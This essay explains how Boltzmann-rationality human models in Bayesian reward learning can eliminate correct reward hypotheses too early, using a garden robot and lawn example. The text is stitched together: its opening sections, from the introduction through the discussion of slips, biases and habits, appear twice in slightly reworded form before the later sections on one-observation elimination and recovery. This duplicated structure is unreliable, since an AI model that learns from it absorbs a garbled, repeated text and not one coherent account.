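# How overconfident models of human rationality eliminate reward hypotheses too early, and how to prevent it

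## How a system infers rewards from human choices

In reward learning, an artificial intelligence system infers what people want from what they do. For many tasks nobody can write the goal down as a formula, so the system searches for a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, that would explain the behaviour it observes. When that behaviour is a person carrying out a task, researchers call the problem inverse reinforcement learning, because it reverses reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour. Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1970s. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of is Google Maps, where researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips.

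People make mistakes, and a system that ignored this would treat every mistake as something the person wanted. The system therefore needs a human model, which is an assumed probability for each choice a person might make, given what the person wants. If that model allows for too little error, one mistake can reduce the probability of a correct account of someone's preferences almost to zero, even though a realistic model would treat the mistake as weak evidence. This failure is premature collapse.

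### Bayes' rule on a lawn

Suppose a delivery robot has to learn how to get around a garden by watching the owner. She can reach the gate by a paved path around the lawn, or faster by walking across the grass. The robot considers only two reward hypotheses, or possible accounts of what she wants. Under the shortcut hypothesis, she cares only about speed, so crossing the grass scores 1 and taking the path scores 0. Under the lawn hypothesis, she wants to spare the grass, so crossing scores 0 and the path scores 1.

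The heavy robot is inclined to drive across because the short way is efficient. If the lawn hypothesis is true, the robot's wheels will ruin the grass. The lawn hypothesis is therefore a cautious hypothesis, because it gives the robot a reason to hold back or ask as long as it keeps some probability.

Before the owner moves, the robot has a prior, here 50% for each hypothesis. The human model then supplies a likelihood, which is how probable the observed choice would be if a given hypothesis were true. Say she crosses, and say the model puts the probability of crossing at 73% under the shortcut hypothesis and 27% under the lawn hypothesis. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales so that the results sum to one:

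P(r | c) = P(c | r) P(r) / Σ P(c | r′) P(r′)

The sum is over all hypotheses r′. The products are 0.365 and 0.135, and dividing each by their total gives a reward posterior of 73% for shortcut and 27% for lawn.

The same step is easier to follow in odds, which start at 1 to 1. The evidence ratio is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Here it is 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and multiplying the starting odds by it gives 2.7 to 1 against the lawn hypothesis. If she crosses again the next day, and the two choices are independent given what she wants, the odds become about 7.4 to 1 and the probability of the lawn hypothesis falls to 12%.

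Behaviour usually contains too little information to identify a single reward function, so the system should assign probabilities to the candidates rather than return only the best one. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), which established the method in its current form, makes this argument and illustrates it with a four-state world in which at least three quite different reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well.

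### The Boltzmann model

The figures of 73% and 27% come from the human model that nearly everyone in this field uses. In the Boltzmann model, the probability that a person with reward r picks option c from a set of options is

P(c | r, β) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 all options are equally likely and the choice carries no information about the reward. As β grows towards infinity, all the probability moves to the best option, and each choice becomes a hard constraint: any reward hypothesis under which some other option would have been better drops to zero. On the lawn, where the two routes differ by 1, β = 1 gives the worse route a 27% chance. At β = 3 the chance is 4.7%, and at β = 5 it is 0.7%.

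The chance of an error also depends on how much worse the wrong option is. At β = 5, a person picks the worse of two options 38% of the time if they differ by only 0.1, but 0.7% of the time if they differ by 1. This relationship is plausible for close calls, but less plausible for someone who crosses the lawn because she is reading her phone, since her inattention has nothing to do with how much she values the grass.

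### Demonstrations, comparisons and stop commands

The formula needs a set of options, but much human behaviour does not involve an explicit one. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that one can usually supply it by specifying two things. The first is the set the person was choosing from, perhaps without noticing. The second is a mapping from each option in that set to something the robot could do, which the reward function can then score.

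In a comparison, the robot shows the owner two routes and she picks one, so the set of options is those two routes. A demonstration is a choice among all the routes she could have walked. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prefer to treat a demonstration as a separate choice at each step, because nobody can select a whole trajectory in advance when outcomes are partly random.

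Jeon and colleagues point out that a stop command is a choice, because the person could also have done nothing. Giving the command corresponds to the robot's motion up to that moment followed by standing still, and doing nothing corresponds to the motion the robot had planned. So if the owner stops the robot at the edge of the grass, she has in effect compared two trajectories and preferred the one that ends there. The state of a person's surroundings can also count as a choice. If the short way across a room goes over a carpet and the carpet is untrodden, people have probably been avoiding it.

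If the choices are independent given the reward, the system multiplies their likelihoods together, and each kind of feedback can have its own β.

The weak point is the set of options, which the system usually has to guess. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to worse inference. If the owner thought the path was closed for repairs, her crossing doesn't show that she preferred the grass to the path. The result also depends on how the designer counts the options, even when the owner and the garden stay the same. Suppose the designer lists ten slightly different lines across the grass and one path, with the same rewards as before and β = 1. The probability of crossing is now 96% under the shortcut hypothesis and 79% under the lawn hypothesis, so the evidence ratio for a crossing falls from 2.7 to 1.2.

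### Where the formula comes from

The formula predates research on reward inference. In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used the two-option form to rank items from paired comparisons. In 1959, the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the general form from the assumption that the relative probability of choosing one option over another should not depend on which other options are available. He called this the choice axiom, and it is now better known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Economists derived the same formula from a different assumption. In their models, from Daniel McFadden's work in 1973 to John Rust's in 1987, the person always takes the best option, but the observer cannot see everything that makes it best. If the hidden influences follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the choices have Boltzmann probabilities from the observer's point of view.

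Ramachandran and Amir combined a likelihood of this form with a prior over rewards. In their version, the exponent contains the long-run value of an action (the total reward to expect if the expert acts well afterwards), multiplied by a coefficient that they describe as one's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. Earlier methods had assumed that the expert was infallible, but theirs allows for mistakes.

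The most widespread use today is in language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers fit a reward model to those marks. The likelihood is the Bradley-Terry model, the Boltzmann formula with two options, in which the probability of preferring the first answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂))).

Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann distribution as the least committal of all the ways of choosing that fall short of the best reward by a given average amount. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) instead derives it from axioms. Suppose the ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values, so that P(a)/P(b) = ψ(r(a) − r(b)) for some function ψ. For any third option c, the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c must equal the ratio of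 a to c, so ψ(d₁) ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the two differences in value. If better options must also be more probable, only an exponential fits, ψ(d) = exp(βd), which gives the Boltzmann formula. Further axioms about how much value an option adds to a menu yield matching equations for planning over time.

This result does not show that people choose this way. Pitis explicitly offers the axioms as a rule for what an artificial agent should do, whereas Luce was trying to model human choice. Pitis also notes that the proof needs at least three options and that, with two, any increasing function of the value difference satisfies the independence axiom. The exponential is therefore a convention for paired comparisons, including the two-route lawn example. This convention matters when modeling people because it sets how quickly the probability of an error falls as the error gets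 worse, which determines whether a single mistake eliminates a hypothesis.

The other limit is that the independence axiom fails when options resemble each other. Pitis gives the example of a choice among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The formula gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of about 91%. The ten lines across the lawn were another example of this problem.

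The Boltzmann formula is also an odd model of fallible people. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that someone who chose exactly by the formula would have to know the value of every action perfectly. The formula adds noise only after the actions have been evaluated, whereas a person with limited time and knowledge makes mistakes in the evaluation itself.

### Why β means nothing without a reward scale

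Only the product of β and the reward appears in the formula. Doubling every reward and halving β therefore leaves every choice probability the same, so no amount of choice data can distinguish the two descriptions. (*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that adding a constant to every option's reward also leaves the probabilities the same, because the constant cancels between numerator and denominator.) Pitis concludes that any claim about the right β is meaningless until someone fixes the scale of the reward. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) concludes that, in models of competing players, assuming the wrong level of noise makes the recovered rewards systematically too large or too small.

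Fixing the scale of the rewards first solves this problem. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) requires the weights in the reward function to be non-negative and sum to one, after which choices that vary enough determine the weights and the noise level separately. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) keeps all values between 0 and 1, so it can convert a belief about people's error rate into a belief about β. An error rate between 0.1% and 5% corresponds to a β of roughly 3 to 7. The lawn rewards also run from 0 to 1, so the same conversion applies. If they ran from 0 to 100, the corresponding β would be 0.03 to 0.07.

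How much this matters depends on the system. When developers fit a reward model freely to comparisons, its scores can scale up or down to suit whatever β they assumed, so setting β to 1 may be little more than a choice of units. But the garden robot's hypotheses specify how large the rewards are, so raising β from 1 to 5 means assuming that the owner chooses more carefully.

Reward sizes also have to match across hypotheses. Suppose a designer adds a third hypothesis, in which the owner treasures the lawn and the path scores 5 instead of 1. At β = 1, she would cross by mistake 27% of the time under the lawn hypothesis but only 0.7% of the time under the new one. The designer meant to represent her caring more, but has also assumed, perhaps without noticing, that she hardly ever slips. A single crossing will then count far more heavily against the new hypothesis, under which driving over the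 grass would do the most harm.

### Slips, biases and missing wants

With the scale fixed, β in practice has to account for every mismatch between what a person does and what the system's hypotheses predict, not just her errors. These mismatches have different causes.

The formula works best for random slips. The owner wants to spare the lawn, but she is sometimes distracted and cuts across it. If she slips 27% of the time, she takes the path on about 73 of 100 walks, and a robot with β = 1 becomes almost certain of the lawn hypothesis. The slips only slow its learning, provided that a run of them early on doesn't lead it to eliminate that hypothesis.

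A systematic bias does not average out like this. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that a fixed β treats every departure from a person's true preferences as uniform noise, when many departures are biased in one direction. Their best-known example is the Linda problem. After reading a description of an outspoken philosophy graduate, most people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, although the first cannot be more probable than the second. More annotators would not correct the answer, because most of them would make the same mistake.

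Habits can also mislead a system that infers rewards. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that people plan with routines they already know. Someone who needs to cross a city may choose between walking and a taxi without thinking of borrowing a friend's bicycle. If she takes the taxi, a naive system may conclude that she likes sitting in taxis. In their simulation, a driver who knows the way to work reaches a nearby landmark by going to work first, then doubling back. A standard Bayesian learner can explain the detour only by inferring that the driver enjoys those streets, and it did worse than a learner whose model included the routine.

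An owner who crosses the lawn every day out of habit, though she would rather spare it, poses the same problem. Lowering β only makes the system reach the wrong conclusion more slowly. At β = 0.1, each crossing multiplies the odds that she prefers the shortcut by only 1.1, but after fifty crossings those odds are about 148 to 1. Ghosal and colleagues nevertheless report that fitting β to data improved reward inference even when the errors were systematic, both in simulation and with real users. I think this is a reason to fit β, which most earlier work had left at 1 or set by hand, but not evidence that noise describes bias well.

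## How a system infers rewards from human choices

Reward learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a system uses people's behaviour to infer what they want. For many tasks nobody can write the goal down as a formula, so the system searches for a reward function (a rule that scores outcomes) that would explain the behaviour it observes. When that behaviour is a person carrying out a task, researchers call the problem inverse reinforcement learning, because it reverses reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour. Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1970s. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of is Google Maps, where researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million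 trips.

People make mistakes, and a system that ignored this would treat every mistake as a sign of what the person wants. The system therefore needs a human model, which assigns a probability to each choice a person might make, given what the person wants. If that model allows for too little error, a single mistake can reduce the probability of a correct account of someone's preferences almost to zero, even though a realistic model would treat the mistake as weak evidence. This failure is called premature collapse.

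### Bayes' rule on a lawn

Suppose a delivery robot learns how to get around a garden by watching the owner. She can reach the gate by a paved path around the lawn, or faster by walking across the grass. The robot's hypothesis space contains only two reward hypotheses, or possible accounts of what she wants. Under the shortcut hypothesis, she cares only about speed, so crossing the grass scores 1 and taking the path scores 0. Under the lawn hypothesis, she wants to spare the grass, so crossing it scores 0 and taking the path scores 1.

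The robot is inclined to drive across because the short way is efficient. But the robot is heavy, and if the lawn hypothesis is true, its wheels will ruin the grass. The lawn hypothesis is therefore a cautious hypothesis, because the robot has a reason to hold back or ask as long as the hypothesis keeps some probability.

Before the owner moves, the robot has a prior, here 50% for each hypothesis. The human model then supplies a likelihood, which is how probable the observed choice would be if a given hypothesis were true. Say she crosses, and say the model puts the probability of crossing at 73% under the shortcut hypothesis and 27% under the lawn hypothesis. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales so that the results sum to one:

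P(r | c) = P(c | r) P(r) / Σ P(c | r′) P(r′)

The sum runs over all the hypotheses r′. The products are 0.365 for shortcut and 0.135 for lawn. Dividing each by their total, 0.5, gives a reward posterior of 73% for shortcut and 27% for lawn.

The same step is easier to follow in odds, which start at 1 to 1. To update them, the system multiplies by the evidence ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Here that ratio is 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. If she crosses again the next day, and the two choices are independent given what she wants, the odds become about 7.4 to 1 against the lawn hypothesis, which then has a probability of 12%.

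The system assigns probabilities to reward functions instead of choosing a single best one because behaviour usually contains too little information to single out one reward. Ramachandran and Amir make this point in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the 2007 paper that introduced this method. They illustrate it with a world of four states in which at least three quite different reward functions explain the same behaviour.

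### The Boltzmann model

The figures of 73% and 27% come from the human model that most of this field uses. In the Boltzmann model, the probability that a person with reward r picks option c from a set of options is

P(c | r, β) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 all options are equally likely and the choice carries no information about the reward. As β grows towards infinity, all the probability moves to the best option, and each choice becomes a hard constraint: any reward hypothesis under which some other option would have been better drops to zero. On the lawn, where the two routes differ by 1, β = 1 gives the worse route a 27% chance. At β = 3 the chance is 4.7%, and at β = 5 it is 0.7%.

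The chance of an error also depends on how much worse the wrong option is. At β = 5, a person picks the worse of two options 38% of the time if they differ by 0.1, but 0.7% of the time if they differ by 1. This is plausible when the options are close in value, but less plausible when someone crosses the lawn because she is reading her phone, since her inattention has nothing to do with how much she values the grass.

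### Demonstrations, comparisons and stop commands

The formula needs a set of options, but much human behaviour does not come with an explicit one. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that we can often supply this set. To do so, we specify the options the person was choosing from, perhaps without noticing, and map each one to something the robot could do, which the reward function can then score.

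In a comparison, the robot shows the owner two routes and she picks one, so the choice set is those two routes. A demonstration is a choice among all the routes she could have walked. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prefer to treat a demonstration as a separate choice at each step, because nobody can select a whole trajectory in advance when outcomes depend partly on chance.

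Jeon and colleagues point out that a stop command is a choice, because the person could have done nothing. Pressing the stop button corresponds to the robot's motion up to that moment followed by standing still, and doing nothing corresponds to the motion the robot had planned. If the owner stops the robot at the edge of the grass, she has in effect compared these two trajectories and preferred the one that ends there. Even the state of a place can count as a choice. If the short route to a goal crosses a carpet that shows no sign of being walked on, people have probably been avoiding the carpet.

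If the choices are independent given the reward, the system multiplies their likelihoods together, and each kind of feedback can have its own β.

The weak point is the set of options, which the system usually has to guess. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to worse inference. If the owner thought the path was closed for repairs, her crossing doesn't show that she preferred the grass to the path. The way the designer counts options also matters. Suppose the owner and the garden stay the same, but the designer lists ten slightly different routes across the grass and one path, with the same rewards as before and β = 1. The probability of crossing is then 96% under the shortcut hypothesis and 79% under the lawn hypothesis, so the evidence ratio for a crossing falls from 2.7 to 1.2.

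### Where the formula comes from

The Boltzmann formula predates its use in reward inference. In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used the two-option form to rank items from paired comparisons. In 1959, the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the general form from his choice axiom, now better known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this axiom, the relative probability of two options should not depend on which other options are available. Economists derived the same formula from different assumptions. In models from Daniel McFadden's (1973) to John Rust's (1987), the person always takes the best option, but the observer cannot see everything that makes it best. If the hidden influences are independent across options and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a skewed bell curve, the observer sees choices with Boltzmann probabilities.

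Ramachandran and Amir combined a likelihood of this shape with a prior over rewards. Their exponent contains the long-run value of an action (the total reward to expect if the expert acts well afterwards). They describe the coefficient in front of this value as the degree of confidence one has in the expert's ability to choose well, so the expert no longer has to be infallible.

Reward inference is most widely used today in language models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and developers fit a reward model to those choices. The likelihood is given by the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula with two options. The probability of preferring the first answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂))), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the first and second answers.

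Several arguments lead specifically to the Boltzmann distribution. Jeon and colleagues show that it has the highest entropy of all choice distributions whose average reward falls short of the best by a given amount, so using it adds the fewest assumptions beyond that shortfall. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the distribution from axioms. It assumes that the ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values, so that P(a)/P(b) = ψ(r(a) − r(b)) for some function ψ. With a third option c, the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c must equal the ratio of a to c, so ψ(d₁) ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), where d₁ = r(a) − r(b) and d₂ = r(b) − r(c). If better options must also be more probable, ψ must be an exponential, ψ(d) = exp(βd), which gives the Boltzmann formula. Further axioms about how much value an option adds to a menu yield matching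 equations for planning over time.

This result does not show that people choose this way. Pitis explicitly offers the axioms as a rule for what an artificial agent should do, whereas Luce was trying to model human choice. The proof also needs at least three options. With two, any increasing function of the value difference satisfies the independence axiom, so the exponential is a convention for paired comparisons such as the two-route lawn. That convention sets how fast the probability of an error falls as the error gets worse, which largely determines whether one mistake eliminates a hypothesis.

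The independence axiom fails when options resemble each other. Pitis gives the example of a choice among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The formula assigns the ten paraphrases a combined probability of about 91%. The ten lines across the lawn are another example.

The Boltzmann formula is also an odd model of fallible people. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that someone who chose exactly by the formula would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly. The formula adds noise only after this evaluation, whereas people with limited time and knowledge make mistakes in the evaluation itself.

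### Why β means nothing without a reward scale

The formula depends only on the product of β and the reward, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves every choice probability the same, and no amount of choice data can distinguish the two descriptions. (Adding a constant to every option's reward also leaves the probabilities unchanged, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves, because the constant cancels between numerator and denominator.) Pitis concludes that any claim about the right β is meaningless until someone fixes the scale of the reward. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) applies this to models of competing players, where assuming the wrong level of noise makes the recovered rewards systematically too large or too small.

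Fixing the scale of the rewards first solves this problem. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) requires the weights in the reward function to be non-negative and sum to one. Sufficiently varied choices then determine the weights and the noise level separately. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) keeps all values between 0 and 1, so it can convert a belief about how often people err into a belief about β. An error rate between 0.1% and 5% corresponds to a β of roughly 3 to 7. The same conversion applies to the lawn rewards, which also run from 0 to 1. If they ran from 0 to 100, the corresponding β would be 0.03 to 0.07.

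The choice of β matters more in some systems than in others. When developers fit a reward model freely to comparisons, its scores can scale up or down to suit whatever β they assumed, so a β of 1 may be little more than a choice of units. But the garden robot's hypotheses specify fixed reward values, so changing β from 1 to 5 makes a substantive claim about how careful the owner is.

The sizes of the rewards also have to match across hypotheses. Suppose a designer adds a third hypothesis, in which the owner treasures the lawn and the path scores 5 instead of 1. At β = 1, she would cross the lawn by mistake 27% of the time under the original lawn hypothesis, but only 0.7% of the time under the new one. The designer meant to represent an owner who cares more, and may not notice that the higher score also implies she hardly ever makes mistakes. A single crossing will then count far more heavily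 against the new hypothesis, even though driving over the grass would do the most harm if that hypothesis were true.

### Slips, biases and missing wants

With the scale fixed, β has to cover, in practice, every mismatch between what a person does and what the system's hypotheses predict, and her errors are only one cause of mismatch.

The formula is best suited to random slips. The owner wants to spare the lawn, but sometimes she is distracted and cuts across it. If she slips 27% of the time, she takes the path on about 73 of a hundred walks, and a robot with β = 1 becomes almost certain of the lawn hypothesis. The slips only delay this conclusion, provided the robot doesn't act too early, after an unlucky run of them.

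A systematic bias does not average out like this. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that a fixed β treats departures from the person's true preferences as uniform noise, although many lean in one direction. In the Linda problem, one of their examples, people read a description of an outspoken philosophy graduate. Most judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller, which cannot be right. Adding annotators would not correct the answer, because most would make the same mistake.

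Habits can mislead a system in a similar way. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that people plan with routines they already know. Someone crossing a city might choose a taxi over walking without thinking of borrowing a friend's bicycle, and a naive system may conclude that she likes sitting in taxis. They also describe a driver who reaches a nearby landmark by taking the familiar route to work and then doubling back. A standard Bayesian learner can explain the detour only as noise or a preference for those streets. In their simulations of such drivers, the standard learner lost accuracy in cases where a learner that accounted for routines did not.

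The same problem arises when an owner crosses the lawn every day out of habit, though she would rather spare it. Lowering β makes the system reach the wrong conclusion more slowly but doesn't prevent it. At β = 0.1, each crossing multiplies the odds that she prefers the shortcut by only about 1.1, yet after fifty crossings those odds are about 148 to 1. However, Ghosal and colleagues report that fitting β to data improved reward inference even when the errors were systematic. That is a good reason to fit β, which earlier work often left at 1 or set by hand, even though random noise is still a poor description of bias.

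The remaining mismatches are not errors. The owner may want something that none of the robot's hypotheses includes. This is one form of misspecification, which means that the truth is not among the possibilities the system considers. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, warns that when a model leaves out part of the situation, the learned reward can include the person's beliefs and constraints as if they were tastes. Rawat and Rust similarly note that a perfectly consistent chooser looks random to anyone who sees less than she does.

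Suppose the paved path floods when it rains, which happens on 27% of days, and the owner crosses the grass on exactly those days, never by mistake. A robot that cannot represent her wish to avoid wet feet will still find that a rationality parameter of β = 1 matches her overall rate of crossing. It will treat each crossing as either an independent slip or independent evidence that she does not care about the lawn. If it starts from even odds, then after seven wet days in a row it will put the odds at about 1,100 to 1 against her caring about the lawn, even though she does.

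## How one observation eliminates a reward hypothesis

In the wet-path example, seven crossings brought the odds against the lawn hypothesis to about 1,100 to 1. Each crossing had only 1 unit of reward at stake. With more at stake, a single crossing can produce the same odds.

Suppose the two routes now differ by 4 units instead of 1, with crossing better under the shortcut hypothesis and the path better under the lawn hypothesis. The robot again starts with 50% on each hypothesis and sees the owner cross once. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of crossing is 1 / (1 + exp(−4β)) under the shortcut hypothesis and 1 / (1 + exp(4β)) under the lawn hypothesis. Dividing the first by the second gives an evidence ratio of exp(4β).

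| β | Evidence ratio | Lawn hypothesis after one crossing, starting from 0.5 | Starting from 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 55 | 0.018 | 0.64 |
| 3 | about 163,000 | 0.000006 | 0.0006 |

Because the prior is even and the stakes are symmetrical, the third column is also the probability that an owner who wants to spare the lawn crosses it anyway. The first row is the earlier example, in which the robot assumed β = 1 and 1 unit was at stake.

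In the second row, such an owner crosses by mistake on 1.8% of her walks, which is an unremarkable error rate. A designer can also assume β = 1 without choosing it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the usual formula omits the coefficient, which is the same as setting it to 1.

In the third row, where β = 3, an owner who walks to the gate once a day would make this mistake about once in 450 years. Few designers believe that about anyone, but β = 3 does not look extreme as a number in a configuration file. A cautious prior gives little protection. In the last column, a robot that was 99% sure of the lawn hypothesis gives it a probability of 0.06% after one crossing.

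### Why costly errors count for so much

The same calculation works for unequal stakes. Suppose the chosen option is better by a under one hypothesis and worse by b under another. The evidence ratio between them is

(1 + exp(βb)) / (1 + exp(−βa))

The denominator lies between 1 and 2, and the numerator lies between exp(βb) and twice that, so the logarithm of the ratio is within 0.7 of βb. The weight of the evidence therefore depends almost entirely on b, which is what the person stood to lose if the contradicted hypothesis were true, and hardly at all on how well the other hypothesis explains the choice. An owner who doesn't care which way she walks is as likely to take the path as to cross the lawn, yet at β = 1 a single crossing favours the hypothesis that she doesn't care over the lawn hypothesis by 28 to 1.

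This is why a single crossing counted so heavily against the hypothesis that the owner treasures the lawn. If she has just reseeded it and a crossing lowers her reward by 12 units, one crossing at β = 1 counts as much as it did when β was 3 and the loss was 4 units.

The rule suits errors that people avoid more carefully when more is at stake, but not those of the owner who is reading her phone. Suppose she wanders onto the grass on 2% of her walks, whether or not she has reseeded it. If an owner who prefers the shortcut misses it equally often, the correct evidence ratio for a crossing is 0.98/0.02, or 49, whatever is at stake. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 comes close to this ratio when 4 units are at stake, but it overstates the ratio by a factor of more than 3,000 at 12 units and understates it at 1 unit, giving 2.7. No single β fits her at every level of stakes, so some designers add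 an error floor, a fixed share of choices that the model treats as random.

### How long it takes to recover

Later choices can restore a hypothesis whose probability has fallen this far. After each choice, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which means adding the log of that ratio to the log odds. When the stakes are symmetrical, each choice raises or lowers the log odds by β times the amount at stake.

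If the stakes are also equal, one walk along the path exactly cancels one crossing. Even at β = 3, it takes the lawn hypothesis from 0.000006 back to 50%. Recovery is slower when the mistake involved high stakes and the later evidence involves low stakes. Suppose β = 1 and the owner crosses the reseeded lawn by mistake, with 12 units at stake. The log odds of the lawn hypothesis fall by 12. If the robot then sees her make ordinary choices with 1 unit at stake, such as stepping around a bare patch, each correct choice adds only 1, so it takes twelve to return to even odds.

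Changing β doesn't change how many correct choices it takes to offset one error. At β = 3, the error subtracts 36 and each correct choice adds 3, so it still takes twelve. A lower β does limit how far the hypothesis's probability falls before those choices are observed.

Twelve is also an optimistic estimate, because it assumes that she makes no mistakes in the small choices. At β = 1, the model predicts that she will get 27% of them wrong, so each small choice adds 0.46 on average and recovery takes about 26 choices. The correct number would be one for the owner with her phone, because her slips don't depend on the stakes.

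### What Ghosal and colleagues prove

Ghosal and colleagues found in their experiments that assuming too much rationality did more harm than assuming too little. Two of their propositions help explain why.

By their Proposition 3, if the person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. This follows because the denominator of the Boltzmann formula is a sum of positive terms, so it is at least as large as the best option's term. An option that is worse than the best one by Δ therefore has a probability of at most exp(−βΔ). In the lawn example, Δ is 4, so the bound is exp(−4β). At β = 1 the bound is 1.83%, and the actual probability is 1.80%.

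The proof gives only an upper bound on the likelihood, which can itself rise with β before it falls. Suppose there are ten routes. The best scores 4, the owner takes one that scores 3, and the other eight score 0. The probability of her choice under the true reward is 10% at β = 0, 24% at β = 1 and 4.7% at β = 3. At moderate β, a small mistake among many worse options rightly counts in favour of the true reward. The exponential decline begins at higher β. Even then, the true reward is eliminated only if a rival hypothesis explains the choice better, as the shortcut hypothesis does in the lawn example, because the posterior depends on how the likelihoods compare.

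Proposition 2 states that the robot becomes more confident, or overconfident, as the assumed β increases. The measure is Shannon entropy, which is highest when all hypotheses are equally probable and zero when one has all the probability. With the lawn's two hypotheses and even prior, entropy starts at 1 bit. After one crossing, it falls to 0.84 bits at β = 0.25, 0.13 bits at β = 1 and about 0.0001 bits at β = 3.

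The proof looks at the two ends of the scale. At β = 0 every choice is equally likely under every reward, so a uniform prior stays uniform and entropy is at its maximum. For the other end, Ghosal and colleagues rewrite the likelihood of the chosen option c as

1 / (1 + Σ exp(β(r(c′) − r(c))))

where the sum runs over the other options c′. As β grows without limit, a single better option makes the sum infinite and the likelihood zero. If c is the only best option, the sum vanishes and the likelihood is 1. If c ties with others for best, the likelihood is 1 divided by the number of tied options.

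The proof does not cover every intermediate increase in β, and the claim can fail there. Suppose the robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses that both favour crossing, one by 4 units and the other by 1, and the owner crosses. The probability of the first hypothesis rises from 50% at β = 0 to 59% at β = 0.6, then falls to 51% at β = 3 and returns to 50% as β grows without bound. The claim can also fail when the prior is uneven. If the robot begins at 90% for the lawn hypothesis and sees a crossing, raising β from zero first makes it less certain, until the two hypotheses are equally likely at a β of about 0.55.

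An infinitely high β eliminates every hypothesis under which another choice was better, but it does not single out one answer, because every reward under which the observed choice was optimal survives. A hypothesis in which the owner saves a second by crossing and one in which she saves her job keep their relative probabilities, and a hypothesis in which she is indifferent survives at half weight.

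Entropy can therefore be a poor warning that a hypothesis has been eliminated too early. If nine of ten equally probable hypotheses favour crossing the lawn and one favours sparing it, a single crossing reduces entropy only from 3.32 to 3.17 bits in the limit of perfect rationality. By this measure the robot is still very unsure what the owner wants, even though the one hypothesis that would have kept it off the grass now has zero probability.

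### When the model allows no errors

At the limit of strict optimality, one crossing gives the lawn hypothesis a probability of exactly zero. Later evidence could raise a probability of 0.000006, but it can't raise zero, because zero times any evidence ratio is still zero. The lawn hypothesis would stay at zero even if the owner took the path every day for the next ten years. The update would fail on the first of those days, because the shortcut hypothesis ruled out the path. Its probability would also drop to zero, and the formula would divide zero by zero.

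This can happen even when the person makes no mistake. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes a novice who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. She wants to keep the cup upright, but even her best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee. The robot compares her demonstration with every motion the arm could physically make, most of which spill less. For any β above zero, it infers that she prefers spilling.

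Jonnavittula and Losey then assume strict optimality, only for their proofs, and compare two ways a robot can be wrong about what the person was able to do. If it assumes she had options she didn't have, it can at worst become certain of the wrong reward and assign the right one zero probability. If it assumes she had too few options, it at worst learns nothing and keeps its prior. Waiting for her to reveal her limits is impractical. With two possible kinds of demonstration, β = 5 and rewards scaled from 0 to 1, the chance that she shows the worse kind at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

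On paper, a finite β never produces an exact zero. In software it can. Standard double-precision arithmetic rounds anything much below 10⁻³²³ to zero, and a robot that multiplies raw likelihoods at β = 1 gets there in fewer than 190 crossings. (Storing logarithms avoids this.)

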